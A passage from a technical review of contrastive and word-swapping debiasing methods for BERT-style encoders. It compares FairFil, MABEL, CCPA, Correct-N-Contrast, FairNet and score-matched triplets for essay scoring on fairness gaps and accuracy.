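| Encoder | No filter | Contrastive term only | Both terms | Task score, no filter → both terms |
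|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, no fine-tuning | 0.354 | 0.179 | 0.150 | – |
| Sentiment of film reviews | 0.291 | 0.191 | 0.182 | 92.7 → 91.6 |
| Question answering | 0.365 | 0.266 | 0.222 | 91.3 → 90.8 |
| Grammatical acceptability | 0.181 | 0.141 | 0.120 | 57.6 → 56.5 |

Sent-Debias, an earlier method that subtracts a few gender directions from the vectors, scored 0.256 on BERT without fine-tuning. It lowered accuracy on film reviews to 89.1 per cent.

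FairFil reduced the effect size in all six tests without fine-tuning, but on the film-review model four of the six effects grew. The average fell mainly because the association between gendered names and maths or arts dropped from 1.153 to 0.099. The average of the other five effects rose from 0.118 to 0.198.

SEAT scores also vary a lot between studies. *Prompt Tuning Pushes Farther, Contrastive Learning Pulls Closer* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023) measured an average effect of 0.621 for untreated BERT on the same six tests, compared with 0.354 here.

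Neither SEAT nor task accuracy shows whether a classifier makes more mistakes about one group than another. The film reviews have no group labels, so a gap between male and female reviewers would not show up in the 91.6 per cent accuracy. Cheng and colleagues did not train an attacker, so leakage is also unknown.

### Error gaps on the biographies

In *MABEL*, He, Xia and colleagues (2022) supplied some of the missing evidence by rebuilding FairFil without its second term and testing it on 206,511 biographies. They also tested their own method, MABEL, which uses pairs of sentences where the first implies the second. MABEL swaps the gendered words in both sentences and trains BERT to make the two sentences as similar to each other after the swap as they were before it.

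Li and colleagues later tested a method called CCPA on the same task. CCPA first learns a continuous prompt, a set of extra input vectors that push the "he" and "she" versions of a sentence apart. It then freezes the prompt and trains BERT to pull the two versions back together. The idea is that training is harder when the versions start further apart, and that this leads to stronger debiasing.

In each case, the researchers then fine-tuned the model to predict professions.

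| Method | Accuracy | Overall TPR gap (points) | Root-mean-square TPR gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 84.1% | 1.2 | 14.4 |
| FairFil, contrastive term only | 83.2% | 0.7 | 14.2 |
| MABEL | 84.9% | 0.6 | 13.2 |
| CCPA | 85.7% | 0.5 | 12.1 |

The overall gap is the difference between the classifier's accuracy for all men and its accuracy for all women. It can be small even when the classifier often misses female surgeons and male nurses, because the two kinds of error cancel out. They don't cancel in the root mean square of the gaps within each profession. FairFil lowered that measure by only 0.2 points, while BERT's own result varied by about one point between runs.

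Fine-tuning may partly explain the null result by undoing the debiasing. He, Xia and colleagues cite earlier work in which debiased models relearned social biases this way. But relearning inside the encoder can't fully explain the result, because FairFil did even worse when they froze the encoder and trained only a final layer. The root-mean-square gap rose from 20.0 to 22.5 points and accuracy fell from 79.6 to 74.7 per cent. The missing second term might have helped, but they did not test it.

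These results also show that SEAT can be misleading. MABEL narrowed the gap between men and women within professions, but it raised BERT's average SEAT effect from 0.354 to 0.499, which alone would suggest that MABEL made BERT more biased.

CCPA reduced the gap by 2.3 points and had the highest accuracy. Li and colleagues did not report results on the biographies for a version without the prompt, so it's unclear how much the harder exercise contributed. The newer *TriCon-Fair* (Lyu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports only overall accuracy on text classification, with no comparison between groups. On film reviews, BERT's accuracy fell from 92.6 to 92.3 per cent.

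### What a list of words can't swap

FairFil assumes that the gender bias in a sentence's vector comes only from its gendered words. Its word list has ten pairs and their plurals, including man/woman, father/mother, his/her and John/Mary. "Husband" is not on the list, so "Her husband is a dentist" becomes "His husband is a dentist". Yet De-Arteaga and colleagues found that their network relied heavily on the word "husband" to predict gender.

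Mechanical replacement also makes mistakes. With "her" mapped to "his", "I met her" becomes "I met his". Longer word lists create other errors. *Model-based Counterfactual Generator for Gender Bias Mitigation* (2023) shows a biography in which a dictionary turned Amy's "Bachelor of Science" into Frank's "Spinster of Science".

Clues that the program does not swap are a deeper problem. "She studied at Wellesley" becomes "He studied at Wellesley", but Wellesley is a women's college, so the name still suggests a woman. Because the name appears in both versions, it helps the scoring network match them, and the contrastive term therefore rewards the filter for keeping it.

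In *On the Interplay between Fairness and Explainability*, Brandl, Bugliarello and Chalkidis (2023) removed obvious gender cues from biographies in five medical professions by replacing pronouns with "they", titles with "Mx" and names with a placeholder. A classifier trained to recover gender from the resulting model was right 65.4 per cent of the time, down from 93.2. But the difference between men's and women's F1 scores grew from 2.0 to 4.2 points, mainly because the model did worse on men.

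The same replacement worked very well on a deliberately extreme training set, in which all nurses and psychologists were women and all surgeons, dentists and physicians were men. The difference in F1 fell from 11.3 points to 0.4, and the F1 score for male nurses rose from zero to 61.5. Changing gendered words can evidently help a lot when those words cause the classifier's errors, but they do not seem to be the main cause in the ordinary biographies.

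Word swapping hardly applies to dialect. The group label in Moji concerns the language of the tweet's author, so changing "he" to "she" changes whom the tweet is about but not its dialect. A program could replace "talmbout" with "talking about", but the tweet's grammar, other spellings and topic would still give clues to the group. Making a true counterpart would require rewriting the whole tweet in another dialect without changing its mood.

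### Word pairs in court judgments

El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026) tested word pairs on legal text in *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification*. The task was to predict which of ten articles of the European Convention on Human Rights an applicant had invoked. They used 11,000 cases from the European Court of Human Rights and fine-tuned LegalBERT, a version of BERT trained on legal documents.

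To the usual classification loss they added a term for each pair of words $(w^+, w^-)$ found in a batch:

$$\max\left(0,\; \cos\big(h(w^+), h(w^-)\big) + 0.5\right),$$

where $h(w)$ is the model's vector for the word in its context. A pair at cosine 0.8 has a loss of 1.3, a pair at right angles has a loss of 0.5, and the loss reaches zero only at a cosine of −0.5 or below. Training therefore pushes the two words towards opposite directions, whereas FairFil tries to bring the two versions of a sentence together.

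The main condition used 38 pairs of opposites, such as sincere/dishonest and skilled/unskilled, rather than demographic words. The pairs were based on a theory from psychology that stereotypes vary mainly in warmth and competence. One control paired the same words at random. Another used either 19 gender pairs, such as man/woman, or 16 ethnicity pairs. Since ethnic groups have no natural opposites, the researchers paired minority terms with words such as "citizen" and "resident".

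They measured disparity as the difference between two groups of documents in how often the model predicted an article, averaged over the seven articles with enough cases. Before the experiments, they decided that 0.05 was the smallest reduction that would matter in practice. They ran each condition with five random seeds.

| Word pairs | Gender disparity | Ethnicity disparity | Change in F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
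| Warmth and competence | 0.149 → 0.156 | 0.119 → 0.117 | −0.014 |
| Same words, random partners | 0.157 → 0.151 | 0.121 → 0.121 | −0.004 |
| Gender or ethnicity pairs | 0.15 → 0.15 | 0.12 → 0.12 | −0.002 |

With the demographic pairs, no seed reached the threshold for either attribute. The largest reductions in a single run were 0.023 for gender and 0.017 for ethnicity, and other seeds produced increases. In the main condition, F1 fell in four of the five seeds, but the F1 ranges with and without the extra term overlapped.

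### Word pairs, contrastive terms or the dataset?

The experiment did not test pulling swapped versions together, so its null result is not evidence against that method. A loss that makes the vectors for "man" and "woman" point in opposite directions should make gender easier to read from them, so there was little reason to expect more equal predictions. El Kacemi and colleagues note that their loss term does not remove associations between demographic words and stereotyped traits.

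Random partners gave the same outcome, so the particular choice of words can't explain the null result either. The term was also strong enough to change the model. In all five seeds, with both the real and the shuffled opposites, the words that an explanation method ranked as most important reproduced the model's predictions less well than before. In the main condition, no weight between 0.01 and 0.5 lowered the average disparity.

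The study's definition of its groups is a more serious problem. A document belonged to the "gender" group if it contained any of 40 gendered words, male or female. The study therefore compared 931 documents with such a word to 69 without one, and did not separate women from men. For ethnicity, it compared 136 documents that contained a term such as "Roma", "refugee" or "minority" to 864 that did not.

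Documents without gendered words may often concern companies, which would bring different complaints than individuals do. In one seed, the untreated model's largest gender disparity was for the article on property, at 0.325. The study measures disparity by demographic parity, which even a perfect classifier fails when the groups' cases differ, so some of the measured disparity may not be bias. Equalized odds would allow for such differences. In the main condition, the equalized-odds gap fell from 0.216 to 0.193 for gender but rose from 0.185 to 0.203 for ethnicity.

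The gender results are also imprecise because one group had only 69 documents. In the same seed, the 95 per cent interval for the change on the fair-trial article ran from −0.100 to +0.050, so a reduction of twice the threshold remains possible.

El Kacemi and colleagues suspect that disparities in these cases have causes that changing individual words doesn't address. They cite Brandl and colleagues, who also failed to narrow the gap between groups in cases from this court. But Brandl and colleagues compared cases against Eastern European states with cases against other states, and the F1 scores for those groups differed by only 0.2 points before debiasing and by 0.5 to 3.0 points after it, depending on which of four methods they used. Because there was almost no gap to begin with, that experiment can't show that gaps in this dataset are unusually hard to reduce.

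The null result therefore applies only to a loss that pushes words apart and to groups defined by keywords. Testing FairFil's idea on these cases would require a loss that pulls swapped versions of the same document together, and groups based on who the applicants were. El Kacemi and colleagues say the most important question their study leaves open concerns better group labels, taken from structured case records.

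## Choosing pairs across groups: toxic comments, FairNet and essay scoring

Word swapping pairs each text with an artificial one. The most direct form of contrastive debiasing instead pairs it with a real text that has the same task label but comes from the other group, and the loss pulls the two together. A strong essay by a second-language writer, for example, would be paired with an equally strong essay by a native speaker. This approach made essay scores more equal. It also helped with toxic comments, but a simpler method did as well there and lost a tenth as much accuracy. Choosing such pairs requires knowing or guessing who belongs to which group, and it assumes that a label means the same thing in both groups.

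### The triplet loss

The simplest loss of this kind compares an anchor $a$, a positive $p$ and a negative $n$:

$$\ell = \max\big(0,\; d(a,p) - d(a,n) + m\big)$$

Here $d$ is the distance between two vectors, and the margin $m$ is a number set before training. The loss is zero when the negative is at least $m$ farther from the anchor than the positive is.

Suppose the anchor is a strong essay by a second-language writer, the positive is an equally strong essay by a native speaker, and the negative is a weak essay by another second-language writer. The distances below are invented, and the margin is 1.

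| Situation | Distance to the positive | Distance to the negative | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.4 | 0.9 | 1.5 |
| The positive moves closer and the negative moves away | 0.6 | 1.7 | 0 |
| Only the negative moves away | 1.4 | 2.4 | 0 |

Before training, the encoder arranges essays more by the writer's language background than by quality, and the loss is high. The last row shows that the triplet loss can fall to zero while the two strong essays stay as far apart as before, so a low loss doesn't prove that the groups have mixed.

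If $d$ is the ordinary Euclidean distance, the loss pulls the positive with the same strength from any distance, as long as the loss is above zero. In the sign-reversed loss, the pull between groups weakens with distance. Suppose a happy AAE tweet has a sad AAE neighbour at cosine similarity 0.8 and a happy SAE neighbour at 0.2, and the temperature is 0.1. The reversed attribute term pulls the happy SAE tweet with a strength of 0.0025. An ordinary contrastive loss, with the happy SAE tweet as the positive and the sad AAE tweet as the negative, pulls it with a strength of 0.9975, about 400 times as much.

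The full loss of Shen and colleagues avoids this problem when its two terms are weighted equally, because the softmax weights then cancel. If positives share only the label with the anchor and negatives share only the attribute, the softmax weights remain, so training concentrates on distant positives and nearby negatives.

Positives from the anchor's own group work against the aim. Tayebi, Yazdani-Jahromi and colleagues (2025), in *FairContrast*, used both kinds of positive on tables of personal data. They paired each man with a high income with a woman with a high income, and gave everyone else a positive from their own group and income class. Under their assumptions, the information that a vector $Z$ and its positive $Z^+$ share is

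$$I(Z; Z^+) = I(Z; Y) + (1-\pi)\,I(Z; A \mid Y),$$

where $\pi$ is the share of positives that come from the other group. Tayebi and colleagues conclude that training suppresses the last term, but their equation implies the opposite. Contrastive training raises $I(Z; Z^+)$, so it rewards the encoder for keeping the attribute whenever some positives come from the anchor's own group. Taking every positive from the other group removes that reward, though in this equation it adds no penalty.

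### Guessing the groups from a first model's predictions

Many datasets have no group labels. *Correct-N-Contrast* (Zhang, Sohoni and colleagues, 2022) uses the predictions of an ordinary classifier in their place. The method has four steps.

1. Train a classifier on the task labels, but stop early or penalise large weights so that it doesn't memorise the training examples.
2. Record its prediction for each training example. Alternatively, sort the examples into clusters by their last-layer vectors, which worked better.
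3. Train a second model. An anchor's positives have the same label but a different prediction from the first model, and its negatives have a different label but the same prediction.
4. Add the contrastive loss to the cross-entropy, with weights of $\lambda$ and $1-\lambda$.

To see why this can work, suppose the first model classifies tweets entirely by dialect, labeling every AAE tweet happy and every SAE tweet sad. A happy tweet that it labels sad must then be in SAE, and a happy tweet that it labels correctly must be in AAE, so pairing the two gives a pair that differs in dialect.

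The guesses are imperfect because real classifiers also make mistakes for other reasons. On two image datasets, the first model's predictions matched the attribute for 94.7 and 84.0 per cent of examples. The method still needs some attribute labels. Zhang and colleagues used a labelled validation set to choose the first model and tune the second.

Their text experiment used a dataset derived from Jigsaw's toxic comments, with labels for mentions of eight identities, such as female, Muslim or Black. Each combination of an identity and a toxicity label formed a group, and the worst-group accuracy is the accuracy for whichever of the 16 groups fared worst. These were the results for BERT in 2022:

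| Method | Attribute labels for the training data | Worst-group accuracy | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | No | 58.6% | 92.1% |
| Just Train Twice | No | 69.3% | 91.1% |
| Correct-N-Contrast | No | 68.9% | 81.7% |
| Group DRO | Yes | 69.8% | 89.0% |

Just Train Twice trains a second model on extra copies of the examples the first model got wrong. Group DRO concentrates training on whichever group currently has the highest loss.

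Correct-N-Contrast raised worst-group accuracy by about ten points but lowered average accuracy by just as much. Just Train Twice achieved the same gain and lowered average accuracy by only one point, so the contrastive pairs showed no benefit on text. Zhang and colleagues write in an appendix that they ran this experiment only once, although their table gives a spread for it.

The pairs probably matched the identities poorly. The first model sorts comments into only two sets, but there are eight overlapping identities, and it may miss a toxic comment because the insult is subtle rather than because of who it is about. Part of the gain may also come from flagging more comments. Ordinary models did worst on rare groups of toxic comments, so a model that flags more comments overall would do better on those groups and worse on the harmless majority.

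The evidence for choosing pairs across groups is much stronger for images. In one dataset, classifiers had to distinguish waterbirds from landbirds, and 95 per cent of the training photographs showed the bird against its usual background. The last column below estimates how much a linear classifier could learn about the background from the vectors. A value of 0.69 would mean that it could identify the background perfectly.

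| How the pairs were chosen | Worst-group accuracy | Average accuracy | Information about the background |
|---|---|---|---|
| By class only | 62.3% | 96.8% | 0.484 |
| Across inferred groups, positives only | 88.9% | 82.3% | 0.327 |
| Across inferred groups, positives and negatives | 88.5% | 90.9% | 0.002 |

Choosing positives across groups raised worst-group accuracy by 26 points, but the pull alone did not hide the background. It brought birds of the same class closer together across the two backgrounds than the full method did, with an average distance of 0.22 compared with 0.60, but left the background much easier to recover. This is possible because two small clusters can be close together and still be easy to tell apart.

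This also limits what a theorem in the paper shows. Zhang and colleagues proved that, apart from a sampling error, the gap between a class's worst-group loss and its average loss is at most $B\,C\,\bar{d}$. The term $\bar{d}$ is the largest average distance between two groups in the class, $B$ limits how much the final layer can stretch a vector, and $C$ limits how quickly the loss changes with the logits. Nearby vectors therefore get similar losses, provided the final layer doesn't magnify the difference between them. The bound doesn't limit how much the vectors reveal about the attribute.

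Adversarial training did far worse on the same images. With groups inferred in the same way, its worst-group accuracy reached at most 67.3 per cent on the birds and 47.2 per cent on photographs of faces, where Correct-N-Contrast reached 88.8 per cent. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the adversary aligned the groups without regard to class, which within-class methods are meant to avoid.

### FairNet: correcting only the likely minority examples

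Correct-N-Contrast changes the model for all examples. In *FairNet*, Zhou, Liu and Jiang (2025) tried to protect overall accuracy by correcting only examples that seem to belong to a minority group. FairNet adds two parts to an ordinary trained model.

- The detector is a small network that reads the vector at an intermediate layer and estimates how likely the example is to belong to the minority group.
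- The low-rank adapter is a small correction to a layer's weights. It replaces the weight matrix $W$ with $W + BA$, where $B$ has only a few columns and $A$ only a few rows, so there are few new numbers to train. The model uses the adapter only when the detector's score exceeds a threshold.

A triplet loss trains the adapter, with a minority example as the anchor. The positive is the average vector of majority examples with the same label, and the negative is the average vector of another class. Both averages come from the original model and stay fixed, so training moves minority examples towards the majority, not the reverse.

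Zhou and colleagues derived a condition under which overall accuracy does not fall. If $p$ is the minority's share of the data, the condition is

$$\frac{\text{share of the minority flagged}}{\text{share of the majority flagged}} \;\geq\; \frac{1-p}{p}\cdot\frac{\text{accuracy the majority would lose}}{\text{accuracy the minority would gain}},$$

where the loss and the gain are what would happen if the adapter were always on. Suppose the minority is 10 per cent of the data and would gain 10 points, while the majority would lose 2. The detector must then flag minority examples at least $9 \times 0.2 = 1.8$ times as often as majority ones.

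The derivation assumes that the adapter affects flagged and unflagged members of a group alike. This assumption may fail for majority examples that the detector mistakes for minority ones, because such majority examples are likely to be unusual.

### FairNet's results on language

The main language test used MultiNLI, in which a model reads a pair of sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The "sensitive attribute" was whether the second sentence contained a negation such as "not" or "never", which models tend to take as a sign of contradiction. The test therefore concerns a misleading shortcut rather than a personal characteristic. In the table, the equalized-odds gap is the average of the gaps in true and false positive rates.

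| Method | Attribute labels | Accuracy | Worst-group accuracy | Equalized-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | 82.6% | 67.3% | 12.5 |
| D3M | None | 81.0% | 72.8% | 8.3 |
| FairNet | None | 82.5% | 73.1% | 8.1 |
| Sebra | Some, in training | 81.5% | 74.2% | 6.5 |
| FairNet | Some, in training | 82.6% | 76.5% | 6.2 |
| Group DRO | All, in training | 80.8% | 78.2% | 5.5 |
| GSTAR | All, in training and use | 80.8% | 76.6% | 6.2 |
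| FairNet | All, in training and use | 82.6% | 78.5% | 4.7 |

D3M deletes training examples that harm the worst group, Sebra ranks examples by how strongly they show the shortcut, and GSTAR sets a separate decision threshold for each group.

FairNet was as accurate as ordinary training in every setting, while the other methods lost between half a point and two points. When all labels were available, its lead in worst-group accuracy was small. Group DRO, which doesn't need the attribute once the model is in use, came within 0.3 points of it. Zhou and colleagues did not report how much the results in this table varied between runs, and they did not include an adversarial method.

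With some attribute labels available, replacing FairNet's triplet loss with cross-entropy lowered worst-group accuracy from 76.5 to 70.1 per cent. Leaving the adapter on for every example raised worst-group accuracy slightly, from 76.5 to 77.2 per cent, but lowered overall accuracy from 82.6 to 81.0 per cent.

A second experiment used HateXplain, a set of social media posts labelled as hateful, offensive or normal and tagged with the communities they target. Zhou and colleagues first trained an adapter for posts about African Americans and then added one for posts about women. With BERT, the equalized-odds gap fell from 20.1 to 9.8 points for race and from 12.9 to 8.2 for gender, and accuracy barely changed. With DistilBERT, a smaller model, the gap for race fell only from 26.5 to 23.0. The gap for gender fell from 11.3 to 7.4, but the difference in demographic parity between posts about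 women and men rose from 7.4 to 12.9. The experiment compared the adapters only with ordinary training, so it doesn't show whether another method would have done better.

### Few attribute labels, or none

Zhou and colleagues varied the number of attribute labels in detail only on photographs of faces, where the task was to predict gender and the attribute was blond hair. With attribute labels for 163 of the 162,688 training images, worst-group accuracy rose from 77.7 to 81.9 per cent. It reached 84.7 per cent with labels for one per cent of the images and 86.0 per cent with labels for all of them.

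Without any labels, FairNet treats examples with unusual vectors as the minority. On the face dataset, this reached a worst-group accuracy of 81.9 per cent, about as good as with 163 labels. The method relies on the minority having unusual vectors, which may not be true of a group that makes up half the data, as each dialect does in Moji.

The gains shrank when the researchers corrupted the labels used to train the detector. With completely useless labels, the detector flagged 9 per cent of the minority and 8 per cent of the majority, and worst-group accuracy fell back to the level reached by ordinary training.

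FairNet's detector works only if the attribute is still readable in the original model's vectors, so it would fail if an earlier debiasing step had hidden the attribute. FairNet can make errors more equal across groups, but it is unsuitable for protecting privacy because it guesses each person's group whenever it makes a prediction. Zhou and colleagues did not train an attacker to recover the attribute from the adapter's corrected vectors, so how much those vectors leak is unknown.

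Wrong group labels generally hurt explicit pairing, because a pair meant to cross groups can end up with both examples from the same group. Zhang and colleagues tested this on coloured digits by replacing true attribute labels with random ones. With a quarter of the labels replaced, the worst-group accuracy of Correct-N-Contrast fell from 80.6 to 53.2 per cent, and that of Just Train Twice fell further, from 78.4 to 43.6 per cent.

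Text written by users can sometimes replace labels for sensitive attributes. In *Debiasing Without Protected Attributes*, Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) predicted whether answers on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, were helpful. They found the directions in which the answers' vectors varied most strongly with the vectors of the users' "About me" texts, and projected those directions out. This often matched or beat erasure with explicit labels for attributes such as country and gender.

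The method isn't contrastive, but self-descriptions could also help choose pairs. They would have to be used carefully, because a profile that mentions a linguistics degree also indicates expertise, which may be relevant to whether an answer about English is helpful. Shao and colleagues still needed attribute labels to test the result, and inferred the gender labels from display names.

### Matching essays by score

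The clearest comparison of cross-group pairs with adversarial debiasing on text comes from essay scoring. *Mitigating Bias in Automated Essay Scoring for ESL Learners via Contrastive Learning* (Fan and Yun, 2026) studies models that gave strong essays by second-language writers lower scores than human raters did. These models predict a number rather than a class, so essays with nearly the same score have to count as having the same label.

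They combined about 24,300 essays by native and second-language writers with about 6,500 essays by English learners only, and rescaled all the human scores to a range of 0 to 1. They trained DeBERTa-v3, a successor to BERT, in three stages.

1. Fine-tune the model to predict the human scores.
2. Remove the scoring layer and train the encoder with the triplet loss, using a margin of 1. The positive is an essay from the other group whose score is within 0.02 of the anchor's. The negative is an essay from either group whose score differs by more than 0.20.
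3. Add a new scoring layer and train it together with the top two layers of the encoder.

The researchers built triplets in both directions, with native essays as anchors and with second-language essays as anchors, which gave about 34,000 in total.

They measured bias on essays that human raters had scored above 0.8. The gap is the average prediction error for native writers minus that for second-language writers. They measured accuracy with quadratic weighted kappa, which compares predictions with human scores and penalises large disagreements most. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

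| Method | Agreement with human scores | Gap for strong essays | Reduction in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No debiasing | 0.728 ± 0.005 | 0.103 ± 0.005 | – |
| More weight on second-language essays | 0.732 ± 0.006 | 0.094 ± 0.006 | 8.7% |
| Contrastive loss without matched scores | 0.739 ± 0.005 | 0.081 ± 0.005 | 21.4% |
| Adversarial debiasing | 0.701 ± 0.008 | 0.071 ± 0.007 | 31.1% |
| Matched pairs | 0.756 ± 0.004 | 0.062 ± 0.003 | 39.9% |

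Matched pairs gave the smallest gap and the best agreement with human scores, while adversarial debiasing reduced agreement. The gap shrank by a similar amount with other cut-offs for a strong essay, from 0.70 to 0.85. Fan and Yun call the unmatched contrastive method "FairFil", but their version did not use the swapped words of the original FairFil.

The accuracy advantage is better supported than the fairness advantage. Each result is an average over only three random seeds, and the two smallest gaps differ by 0.009, not much more than the adversarial method's standard deviation of 0.007. Fan and Yun also tested the adversary with only one weight, 0.1. Between 2021 and 2022, better tuning greatly improved adversaries' results on tweets, and it might do the same here. The choice of encoder mattered more than any debiasing method, since untreated RoBERTa had a gap of 0.203, almost twice DeBERTa's.

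After training on matched pairs, the model scored essays about 0.03 too low overall, so a smaller gap could come partly from lower scores for native writers. Fan and Yun list each group's average error among their measures but don't report it, so the size of this effect is unknown. They found 214 second-language essays that the original model had underscored by more than 0.05 and whose scores rose by more than 0.05 after the training. Sentences in these essays averaged 21.8 words, compared with 16.2 for all second-language essays. Fan and Yun infer that the original model had mistaken complex sentences for errors. But essays that the model underscores are likely to be better than average, so a fairer comparison would be with other second-language essays of the same quality.

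### How close the match must be, and in which direction

Fan and Yun also trained versions with one setting changed at a time.

| Version | Agreement with human scores | Reduction in the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Scores within 0.02, both directions, margin 1 | 0.756 | 39.9% |
| Scores within 0.01 | 0.751 | 34.0% |
| Scores within 0.05 | 0.748 | 23.3% |
| Native essays as anchors only | 0.741 | 21.4% |
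| Margin 0.5 | 0.749 | 28.2% |
| Margin 2 | 0.718 | 37.8% |

Looser matching pairs essays of different quality, while tighter matching leaves fewer pairs to choose from. The data had only training and test sets, with no validation set for choosing settings. If the researchers chose 0.02 because it did best on the test essays, the main result is somewhat too favourable.

The choice of anchor determines which essays the loss pushes away from the negatives. With only native anchors, the loss never directly separates a strong second-language essay from a weak one. Both directions pull a given pair together equally, because the distance between two essays is the same whichever is the anchor. The difference in what gets pushed away may be why direction matters, but the version with both directions also had twice as many triplets, and no experiment separated the two explanations. FairNet's one-sided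 training did reduce gaps, so pulling in only one direction can work, at least when the targets are fixed averages.

### What a match assumes

Pulling two examples together because they have the same label makes sense only if the label means the same thing in both groups. Suppose raters take 0.1 off every essay by a second-language writer. An essay that deserves 0.8 then gets 0.7, and the method pairs it with a native speaker's essay that deserves 0.7. Training then pushes the encoder to represent the two essays as equally good. A model that reproduced the raters' scores exactly would have a gap of zero, even though it scored every second-language writer 0.1 too low, because the test uses the same raters' scores as the truth.

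Combining two collections of essays adds a similar risk. About two thirds of the second-language essays came from a collection written only by learners, while every native essay came from the other collection. Many matched pairs therefore join essays from different collections. Rescaling both sets of scores to a 0 to 1 range doesn't guarantee that a score of 0.7 means the same quality in each.

In *BRIDGE the Gap*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared science test answers by English learners and other students that human raters had given the same score. A linear classifier could still distinguish the two groups from BERT's vectors. Given a random answer from each group, it ranked the pair correctly with a probability between 0.79 and 0.83, where 0.5 is chance. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to language style. They explicitly assume that equal scores reflect comparable content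 and that any remaining differences should average out over many answers. But averaging removes only random errors. If raters consistently marked English learners down, the learners' answers would have better content than other students' answers with the same score, however many answers were compared.

Biased labels are more of a concern for essays and toxic comments, where the label records someone's judgement, than for the biographies, where it is a stated profession. Biased labels would affect any method that compares people with the same label, including Chi and colleagues' loss and every measure based on equalized odds.

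Matching also requires enough examples from each group. Only 3.76 per cent of the English learners' science answers had high scores, so the same few answers would have to serve as positives repeatedly. Wang and colleagues created more by having a language model rewrite other students' high-scoring answers in the style of real English learners. A second model then filtered out answers that didn't look authentic. They report that adding the generated answers reduced the bias against high-scoring learners about as much as adding real ones did.

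Such answers might correct some of the raters' bias if the rewriting preserves the content, because each gets its high score from another student's answer rather than from a rater's reaction to a learner's English. Testing the model against the original human scores could not confirm this correction, since a model fairer than the raters would appear to score learners too high.
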